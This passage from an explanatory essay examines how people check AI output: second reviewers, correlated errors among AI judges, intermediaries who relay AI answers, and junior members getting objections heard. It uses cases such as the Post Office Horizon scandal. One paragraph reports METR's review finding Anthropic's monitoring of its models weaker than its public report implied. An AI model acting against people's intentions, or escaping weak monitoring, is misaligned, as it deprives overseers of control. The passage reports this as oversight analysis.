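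In a parallel simulation at NASA Ames, two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error, which shows that a second trained pilot doesn't eliminate automation bias. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

The co-pilots may have helped so little for several reasons. They had the multiplication to do, and when they noticed a problem, they had to tell the pilot in time, which can be harder when the pilot outranks them. Sharing the task may also have reduced their effort. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

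### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 percent of an AI's wrong answers. If a second reviewer independently catches 40 percent of the rest, the two together catch 64 percent. But if the second reviewer sees that the first has approved an answer, and so catches only 10 percent of the remaining errors, together they catch 46 percent. The first reviewer may also relax, knowing that someone else will look. If that lowers the first reviewer's rate to 30 percent and the second still catches 10 percent of the rest, together they catch 37 percent, which is less than the 40 percent the first reviewer would catch alone.

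A second reviewer can also reject right answers. Suppose that 100 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that each reviewer independently catches 40 percent of the wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of the right ones. If either reviewer can block an answer, adding the second one stops 24 more wrong answers but also blocks about 43 more right ones. So someone has to settle the reviewers' disagreements instead of letting every rejection stand.

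*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured what second readers do when they can see the first reader's work. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Marks on the images showed what a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI, had found suspicious.

The second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, or 38 percent, and removed 193 of 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly and added 55 new false alarms. Their 38 percent is low compared with the 84 percent of cancers that first readers found on average, but the cancers that one reader misses are usually harder for anyone to see. The second readers always had the first reader's marks in front of them, so the study can't separate the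 effect of that difficulty from the effect of seeing the marks.

The second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a mistake when it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. They also corrected the first reader more often when they knew whether it was a person or the AI (19 percent of cases) than when they did not (14 percent). People may therefore defer to colleagues even more than to machines. If so, a reviewer may be less critical when checking a colleague's approval of an AI's answer than when checking the answer directly.

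### Majority votes and shared errors

If three people are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five such people, it is right 84 percent of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. The effect reverses when people are usually wrong, as they may be on a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. If three people are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35 percent of the time.

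Now suppose that the three people who are right 70 percent of the time all consult the same AI, which is also right 70 percent of the time. Each adopts its answer in 60 percent of cases, chosen at random, and judges independently in the rest. Each person's accuracy is still 70 percent, but the shared source makes their agreement less informative:

| | Independent judgements | Same AI consulted |
|---|---|---|
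| Majority is right | 78% | 73% |
| All three agree | 37% | 60% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 93% | 81% |

When the AI is wrong, the majority is also wrong 81 percent of the time. If all three people always adopted the AI's answer, they would be unanimous in every case and right in 70 percent of them, the same as the AI alone.

For numerical estimates that a group averages, a simple formula gives the effective number of independent judgements:

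effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, assuming that r is the same for every pair and everyone's errors vary equally. The formula comes from variance, a measure of how widely errors spread. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. Correlated errors multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average is only as good as that of a smaller independent group.

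If ten builders estimate the cost of a repair and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent estimates. A hundred such estimates are worth just under 2, and the limit for any number of them is 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. Even these figures can be too high, because averaging does not remove an error that all the builders share, such as leaving out the same tax. This calculation is only a rough guide for majority votes, because their result also depends on how accurate each voter is and which cases the voters get wrong together.

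### Using another AI as the reviewer

Another AI is usually cheaper than another person, so organisations may use several models to check one another. Copies of the same model add little to the check. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of one model discussed their estimates, and the answer they agreed on was no more accurate than the average of the model's separate answers.

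Models from different companies also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72 percent of 1,000 questions, about the same as the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, while independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

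The test counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change greatly with the choice of baseline and the treatment of difficult questions.

A panel can still be useful when its members are far from independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 between different families. Adding a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt.

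In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But some of the correlation comes from unpredictable events rather than shared mistakes in reasoning. If three forecasters all sensibly give an event a 50 percent chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 50 points in the same direction.

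The models in these two studies are now old, but better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

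Choosing the most accurate models may produce a panel whose members are more alike than they need to be. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with weaker but less similar ones. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They also found that no single number describes a panel's worth. Their full panel of 32 models was worth about two independent votes by the usual formula, but between two and four people when the aim was to estimate how human opinion divides.

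### Groups that share an AI

People who discuss an AI's prediction in a group might notice mistakes that an individual would accept. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested this with COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared 93 individuals with 92 online groups of two or three people. Everyone saw the defendant's profile and the tool's prediction, and each group then had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

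| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the tool's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed both the tool's right and wrong predictions more often than the individuals did. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The tool was right on only about 57 percent of the profiles in the pool, so following it more often could not have helped much. With a better tool, following it more often might have made the groups more accurate than the individuals.

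Judging by the chat logs, the tool gained influence because some groups opened their discussion with its prediction and others used it to settle disputes. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Groups were required to agree, which may have encouraged this. Groups whose members' initial judgments of defendants differed more relied on the tool less, but they were not more accurate.

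COMPAS is a simple scoring tool that predates today's chatbots. Language models can also make people's work more alike when each person uses one privately. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers received story ideas from an AI. Readers judged their stories more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Varying the AI's personas may prevent this. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a small study, plots from deliberately varied personas did not make people's stories more alike.

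The evidence that models' errors spread to human judgement is less clear. Spiro looked for this effect among users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, after the release of ChatGPT. Their forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning about events. The study could have missed a small effect, and these users were much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

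Shared models can also make a second organisation a weaker check on the first. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected. But when one employer's model wrongly rejects an applicant, applying elsewhere is less likely to help if the next employer's model tends to make the same mistake.

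### Advice from several AIs at once

An organisation might instead show one person the answers of several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered before and after seeing the advice.

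In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with help from three AIs than with help from one. Their accuracy was about 74 percent rather than 71 percent in the income task, and 68 percent rather than 64 percent in the dating task. There was no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a strong effect. The table shows how often people working with three AIs kept a right answer when most of the AIs were wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when most were right.

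| Task | Kept a right answer: all three AIs wrong | Kept a right answer: two of three wrong | Corrected a wrong answer: all three AIs right | Corrected a wrong answer: two of three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI dissented, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority but also less willing to accept a correct one. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed. Some participants reasoned this way, while others said repeated answers made them feel pressured to agree. The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed, so differences between the cases may explain part of the effect.

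When people saw answers from five AIs, their accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, and the closer split also lowered their confidence in two of the tasks. Showing more opinions therefore helps little when the person has no way to decide between them. If an organisation shows a panel's answers, it should include the minority's answer and reasons, because the majority's answer alone would look like a consensus.

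### Keeping the judgements separate

The second person is most useful when they judge the case without knowing what the AI or the first person decided. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a way to do this with few extra readings. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer judges the case separately to break the tie.

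The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They combined answers people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. Depending on the task, 22 to 49 percent of cases needed the second person.

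The improvement came from accepting more good advice. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, while the independent tie-breaker sided with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received its advice kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice. It is therefore a poor choice where an AI's rare errors could be disastrous, unless any disagreement about a serious danger leads to an investigation instead of a vote.

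In the fracture example, where the AI is right 90 percent of the time and each doctor 80 percent, the first doctor and the AI agree on the right answer for 72 of 100 scans and disagree on 26. If a second doctor decides the disputed scans and is right on 80 percent of them, the final answer is right for about 93 scans, compared with 90 for always accepting the AI's answer. The result is the same as a majority vote of the AI and both doctors, but the second doctor reads only 26 scans instead of 100. Disputed scans are probably harder than average, though, and the second doctor has to be right on more than 69 percent of them for the procedure to beat the AI alone. A hospital can measure this rate on old scans before adopting the procedure.

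Some screening programmes already keep the readings separate. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram independently without seeing the AI's result. Every case that a radiologist or the AI flagged as suspicious then went to a consensus meeting, where the AI's result was available. The EU's AI Act also requires two people to separately verify certain biometric matches.

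A committee can follow the same order for a judgement call, although such a call has no right answer for a tie-breaker to find. Before seeing the AI's recommendation or talking to one another, each member writes down a preference, the main reasons for it and what would change their mind. The members then discuss their differences and look at the AI's case. If they need an AI to form their first view, they can use models from different companies, but looking at different evidence will probably help more. For the choice between a scanner and nurses, one member could study the nurses' submission, another could call a hospital that bought the same scanner, and at least one could work without AI.

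Members should also record which sources and which AI they used. If five members favour the scanner and four of them got their main argument from the same chatbot, the chair should not count that argument as four independent reasons.

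## Checking claims made by people who speak for the AI

A committee member who says "I asked the AI, and it recommends the scanner" is acting as an intermediary, a person who runs or interprets an AI system and reports its output to others who do not see it directly. The rest of the committee has to judge both how good the AI's answers are and how faithfully the member has reported them. An AI's excellent record doesn't help the committee if the intermediary passes on only the answers he or she likes.

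### What the intermediary decides

An intermediary chooses what to ask the AI, and that choice strongly affects the answer. "What would a new scanner do for our patients?" will produce a case for the scanner, while "Would a scanner or two more nurses help our patients more?" may not. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives an example from criminal law, where prosecutors must look for material that might help the defence. An AI that searches five million documents for evidence that someone knew about a fraud may find those containing words like "fraud" and "fake" but miss an ordinary-looking email that helps the accused. The prosecutor could still truthfully tell the court that an AI had searched every document, even though it hadn't been asked to look for material that helps the defence.

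A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the intermediary also decides how many times to ask, and then what to pass on. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between a person who relays AI output to a group, a person who discloses it selectively, and an AI that relays a junior member's message. Finally, the intermediary interprets the output, and can turn "this clause may be unenforceable" into "the AI found a problem with the contract".

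### How five attempts can produce a yes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its contract lets it return a scanner within a year. The wording is unclear, and the AI answers yes 30 percent of the time. If a manager who wants the scanner asks five times, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. With nine attempts, it is about 96 percent. The manager can then truthfully tell the committee that the AI said yes.

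How strongly the AI's yes suggests that the contract allows returns depends on what the manager left out. Suppose that the AI answers yes 80 percent of the time when a contract allows returns and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't, and that the committee initially considers both cases equally likely.

| What the committee learns | Chance that the contract allows returns |
|---|---|
| The AI ran once and answered yes | 73% |
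| At least one of five answers was yes | 55% |
| Exactly one of five answers was yes | 2% |
| Exactly four of five answers were yes | 94% |

A committee that hears only "the AI said yes" will probably assume that the manager asked once. If the manager in fact got one yes and four noes, the full record is strong evidence against the claim. (The table treats the five runs as independent. A badly worded contract may mislead the AI every time, so four yeses out of five are usually weaker evidence than 94 percent suggests.)

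An honest manager can do the same thing by accident. People tend to ask again when an answer looks wrong and stop when it looks right, so someone who expects a yes will keep asking until they get one. Rewording the question also gives them another chance to get the expected answer. The manager can avoid this by deciding how many times to ask before starting and reporting every answer.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

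Suppose a colleague who has read the contract without AI disagrees with the manager. The committee members aren't lawyers and have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use in this situation: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, qualified people's opinions of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

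The committee can start by asking the manager and the colleague to answer each other's arguments. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect skill at debating rather than knowledge, and AI makes this problem worse because it can supply the replies. In the farming trial, most analysts repeated their agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. The committee should give more weight to an argument that leads to something it can check, such as a clause it can read.

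Agreement from others counts as evidence only if they could have noticed a mistake. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers is no more evidence than the guru's word alone. A deputy who has read only the manager's summary of the AI's answer is in the same position as those followers.

Qualifications can mislead because an intermediary needs both skill with AI and knowledge of the subject. The manager may be the hospital's best user of AI and still be unable to recognise a bad reading of a contract. Interests are easier to judge. If the manager has campaigned for the scanner for a year, the committee has good reason to ask how many times the manager ran the AI.

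Track records are the most useful of the five, but people seldom keep them. Goldman pointed out that someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check a prediction by looking at the sky on the day. The committee can likewise note what the manager reported from the AI and check later whether it was true. This record covers the AI and the manager together, whereas a developer's accuracy figures cover only the AI.

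### The Dutch police officers who replaced an algorithm

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2021), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, followed a group of intermediaries in the Dutch police for 31 months. One researcher spent 565 hours observing them at a station in a large city. The police had built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), a program that predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were likely. It used three years of crime records and facts about each area, such as house prices, and showed its predictions as coloured squares on a map.

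The managers who decided where to send patrols never really looked at the map. They left it to intelligence officers, low-status back-office staff whose main job had been searching police databases. The data scientists who built CAS expected these officers to explain the predictions to the managers, but didn't think the officers needed to understand how the program made them.

At first the officers copied every prediction into a list, which the managers found too long to use. The officers then tried to find out the reasons for each prediction, because the right response depended on them. If a square was red because of past burglaries, patrols might help, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, the police might do better to tell them to improve their locks. One officer said that even the top three reasons would be useful. The data scientists replied that it wasn't easy to tell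 why the algorithm had made a particular prediction, and explained which variables it used overall. But CAS used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted variables, so the data scientists could probably have ranked the largest contributions to each prediction. That would not have established the causes of the crimes, but it would have given the officers more information for choosing a response.

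Without this information, the officers supplied their own explanations. They cut the list from an average of 28 time periods to five and from 56 locations to two, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them. They added details such as "outdated locks" and sometimes the names of possible suspects. The managers liked the shorter reports and gave the officers a regular place in their meetings. Burglaries in the area fell by 47 percent in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime.

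The officers eventually stopped relying on CAS. They had someone build a spreadsheet tool that sorted past police reports but made no predictions, and they based their advice on this tool and their own judgement. They presented the advice on a single slide that named no source. The head of their department said they should keep these choices from the managers because the managers only needed a clear recommendation. The managers usually followed the advice and never noticed the change.

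The officers may well have improved the advice. They had found that CAS predicted break-ins to cars in places where cars weren't allowed, and that it apparently counted a burglary that happened at some point between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. as happening at 8. But Waardenburg and colleagues describe no test of whether the officers' advice predicted crime better than CAS did, and the managers couldn't ask for one because they didn't know the source had changed. The risk was greatest where the officers named suspects, since a manager could mistake an officer's hunch for the result of a calculation.

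The study covered only one station, so it can't show how often intermediaries do this, but it does show that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The managers had asked for "as little as possible", and the officers left out the source along with other details. Labelling each recommendation as a CAS prediction, an edited prediction or the officers' own view would have added only a few words to the slide.

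### The Post Office and Horizon

In the Post Office scandal, the people who spoke for a computer system, Horizon, were also accusing others of crimes. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to British post offices from 1999, and sub-postmasters, who run local branches, used it to record their transactions. If Horizon showed more money than the branch had, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall that the sub-postmaster had to explain.

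Often no money was missing and the software had made an error. Lloyd's Press Association report, *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at about 1,000. Some went to prison or lost everything they owned, and some took their own lives.

The courts had to choose between a sub-postmaster's word and the records of the Horizon computer system, and the organisations that ran Horizon vouched for it. Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. A Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence about Horizon for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. Three years later, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known of bugs that he left out of his statements in other prosecutions.

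Sub-postmasters had little chance of finding such bugs themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists obstacles they faced, such as high costs, reluctance to disclose evidence, and a lack of technical knowledge among everyone involved, including judges.

Applying Goldman's tests would have raised doubts even for someone without technical knowledge. The Post Office was the supposed victim of the thefts, often the prosecutor, and dependent on Horizon to run its business, so it had strong reasons not to find fault with the software. Fujitsu's staff were vouching for their own company's product. The rise in convictions was also suspicious. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The yearly average rose from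 about eight to more than 50.

The Post Office could have argued that a better accounting system was exposing thefts that had gone unnoticed. That was a reasonable hypothesis, but it needed a test that didn't rely on Horizon, such as tracing where the stolen money had gone.

The sub-postmasters eventually won by suing in a large group. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls, according to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. Lord Beamish, a member of the House of Lords who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, says the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed the convictions. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, according to Lloyd.

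### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made it harder for the sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, anyone who used a computer's records as evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this rule. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this change. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked.

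But the defence usually needs error logs and technical records to raise such a doubt, and the other side may hold them. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking the House of Lords in March 2026 how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence against them. An intermediary who keeps the AI's output private and tells critics to prove it wrong puts them in the same position.

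The presumption was still in force during that debate. The ministry had asked for evidence, due by April 2025, on whether to change it, but has not published the summary of responses it promised. Baroness Chakrabarti and others proposed an amendment to end the presumption. In Westminster Brief's record of the debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, said he understood that she preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run trials. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

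The government is cautious because computer evidence is now part of a great many trials, including high-volume cases such as driving offences, and proving that every device worked could slow them all down. The ministry therefore suggested that any reform should cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI. It would leave out breathalyser readings, as well as evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. He didn't say how much time or money those rules require, but the narrower reform would avoid much of the burden.

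### When only one person has AI

Giving some people access to a system and not others can help, though the police and Post Office cases suggest it is dangerous. In *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, Han and Ren (2025) found a benefit in an experiment with 60 pairs of Chinese university students. Every pair first wrote a press release about an electric bicycle without AI, then one about augmented-reality glasses. In 40 randomly chosen pairs, one member could use a chatbot called Kimi for the second task, and in the other 20 both could. Marketing professionals who didn't know which pairs had AI rated the press releases from 1 to 7.

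| | No AI | One member has AI | Both have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 7 | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Difference between what the two members said | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Pairs with one AI user did better work in less time than pairs with two. They also disagreed more, and Han and Ren's analysis links the disagreement to better writing. The last row measures how much the two members' contributions to the conversation differed, and higher numbers mean a bigger difference. Pairs with one AI user scored about the same as pairs without AI, while pairs with two scored lower. So unequal access probably preserved the differences that people have without AI more than it created new ones.

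In pairs with one AI user, one member also tended to ask most of the questions, and pairs with this pattern tended to finish faster. Han and Ren think this was the member without AI, which is plausible, but they measured only how unevenly the questions were divided. The comparison with no AI is also weaker than the other comparison, because the task without AI always came first and involved a different product.

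The experiment doesn't show that intermediaries report accurately. A press release about an imaginary product contains little for an AI user to misreport, and the partners were students who sat together and could question each other at any time. By contrast, the police managers checked their phones while the intelligence officers presented. The result does support having at least one person in the room who hasn't used the AI, provided they ask questions and get answers.

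### Why people hide that they used AI

An intermediary may also present the AI's answer as their own, and they have good reason to, since people think less of those who admit to using AI. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to judge them as lazier and less competent if they used AI at work. Participants who read about employees did rate those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task, the penalty came mainly from managers who seldom used AI themselves. It was also smaller when AI was clearly useful for the job.

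*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found a similar loss of trust in 13 experiments. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16 percent when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and various ways of wording the disclosure didn't prevent this. It fell even more when someone else exposed the AI use.

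People are therefore better off admitting that they used AI only if they expect to be found out. Colleagues seldom find out, so the penalty for admitting it mostly encourages people to hide the source. It also falls on those who give the committee the information it needs to check their claims.

In other situations, mentioning the AI makes a claim more persuasive, as it did in the groups that let a risk tool settle their disputes. A manager may cite the AI to a committee that trusts it and leave it out in front of one that doesn't. A chair who asks about AI use only when someone mentions it will miss the second case. It is better to ask everyone who presents an analysis, and to treat the answer as routine. This won't remove the penalty for disclosing AI use, since compulsory disclosure also lowered trust, but it stops people from gaining an advantage by not mentioning it.

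### Claims that outsiders can't check

Sometimes an intermediary has a legitimate reason to withhold the evidence. AI companies often have to report on systems and results that they cannot safely make public, and readers must decide how much to trust the company.

One solution is to let an independent organisation see the private evidence. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a *Review* of this part of the report in October 2026. METR thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also convinced METR that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence implied.

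Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but leaving them out made its monitoring look better than it was. Readers of METR's review also have to trust its description of the examples, but this is still an improvement because METR has less reason than Anthropic to want the monitoring to look good.

A harder case is the *Joint Statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on Recent Advances in Cryptography* (December 2026). The two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments, and said they had restricted access to the findings. This is sensible, because publishing a method for breaking a code could help criminals use it. But they also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and outsiders can't check that.

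Outsiders can partly check the company's claims. If a method works in practice, an outside cryptographer could create a new encrypted message and ask the company to read it. Success would show, without revealing the method, that the company can break the code. Whether the public is safe would still depend on who else might find the method and how soon people can replace the vulnerable systems. Outsiders need independent experts who have seen the findings to check claims about public safety.

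People can check an AI-written mathematical proof without trusting the company or the AI if it comes with a version for Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Anyone can download the proof and run the check. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, with a Lean version. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses these results in *The Mathocalypse* and a later blog post.

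People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture and that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. They can do this by reading the definitions and assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Few workplace claims can be proved like this, but many can come with something others can check, such as a calculation to rerun or a page reference to look up.

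### What to ask for

Before a committee relies on what an intermediary reports from an AI, it should ask for four things:

- The prompt, including any documents the intermediary gave the AI, the name of the model and the date. A leading question is easy to spot once others can read it.
- The full output, preferably as a saved record of the conversation rather than a pasted extract. It will show any doubts or conditions that the summary left out.
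- The number of runs, including those with different wording and those the intermediary abandoned, and how many gave each answer.
- An independent rerun by someone who writes their own question and doesn't know which answer the intermediary got.

A rerun should include several attempts. In the contract example, where the AI answers yes 30 percent of the time, five new runs have only a 3 percent chance of producing four or more yes answers. If the AI instead answers yes 80 percent of the time, the chance is 74 percent. Five runs on one contract take a few minutes, which is little effort when the hospital is buying a scanner it can't return. For a minor claim, the prompt and the output are usually enough without a rerun. If the material is confidential, a second person who already has access can do the rerun and tell the committee the result.

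Rerunning the AI shows whether the intermediary reported its answer fairly, but an AI can give the same wrong answer every time. Printing a Horizon balance again would have produced the same false shortfall. To find the error, someone had to compare the balance with records that didn't come from Horizon. For the scanner contract, someone who understands contracts has to read the clause.

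## Getting objections heard in a technical team

The person who reads the clause may find that both the AI and the manager are wrong, and then has to say so. This is hardest for someone junior. An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing that makes a junior member reluctant to contradict a senior one. When it is steep, a team can make a bad decision even though one of its members knows better.

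### How standing affects who is heard

Suppose a software team is deciding whether to release an update tonight, and the lead engineer wants to go ahead. A new engineer has noticed that nobody has tested the backup, but may keep quiet or mention it so mildly that the lead pays no attention.

Expectation states theory, from sociology, explains why the lead's view may count for more even if nobody is afraid to speak. People who work together form expectations about how well each of them will do the task, based partly on rank, age, gender and other signs of status, whether or not those matter for the task. They give the people they expect to do well more chances to speak, and judge their suggestions more favourably. The resulting influence makes those people look more able. Two people who are right equally often can therefore have very different influence.

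Deferring to someone's standing is often sensible. A lead who has released a hundred updates probably knows more about releases than a newcomer, but that experience doesn't show whether this backup works.

*Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented in August 2026, reports two experiments on whether gender affects an AI's influence as it does a person's. In the first, participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but as much from an AI as from men, whether the AI was presented as male or female. In the second experiment, presenting the AI as male or female made no difference to its influence in either of the two types of task used.

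The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. If the pattern holds in workplaces, a team may take the same objection more seriously from an AI than from a woman. The experiments did not test what happens when a woman and an AI disagree in front of a group.

### How airlines trained crews to speak up

By the 1970s, aircraft had become so reliable that most airline accidents involved mistakes by the crew. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were so occupied with a faulty landing-gear light that they didn't notice the plane descending. In 1978, United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but didn't get the captain to see how urgent the shortage was.

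*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how such accidents led the industry and government to develop crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the information, equipment and people available to them.

A junior pilot's objection can go unheard because the captain dismisses it or because the junior pilot never makes it. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) gives an example of each. On First Air flight 6560 in 2011, the first officer repeatedly warned that the plane was off course and suggested abandoning the landing. The captain, who had much more Arctic experience, blamed the instruments' readings on the nearby magnetic pole. The crash killed 12 people, including both pilots. On Korean Air cargo flight 8509, the first officer noticed a domineering captain's error and did nothing. Fabre attributes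 this to fear of reprisal, which is plausible but hard to confirm, since everyone on board died. In a 1970s simulator study, captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly a quarter of first officers failed to take over.

Crew resource management teaches captains to brief the crew, invite information and alternatives, and judge "what is right, not who is right". It teaches junior members to volunteer information and to keep trying until they know the other person has understood. A message counts as communicated only when the listener has responded to it. Pilots also learn to say what they are about to do, have a colleague verify it, and watch the result together. Because the training treats errors as inevitable, pointing one out carries less stigma.

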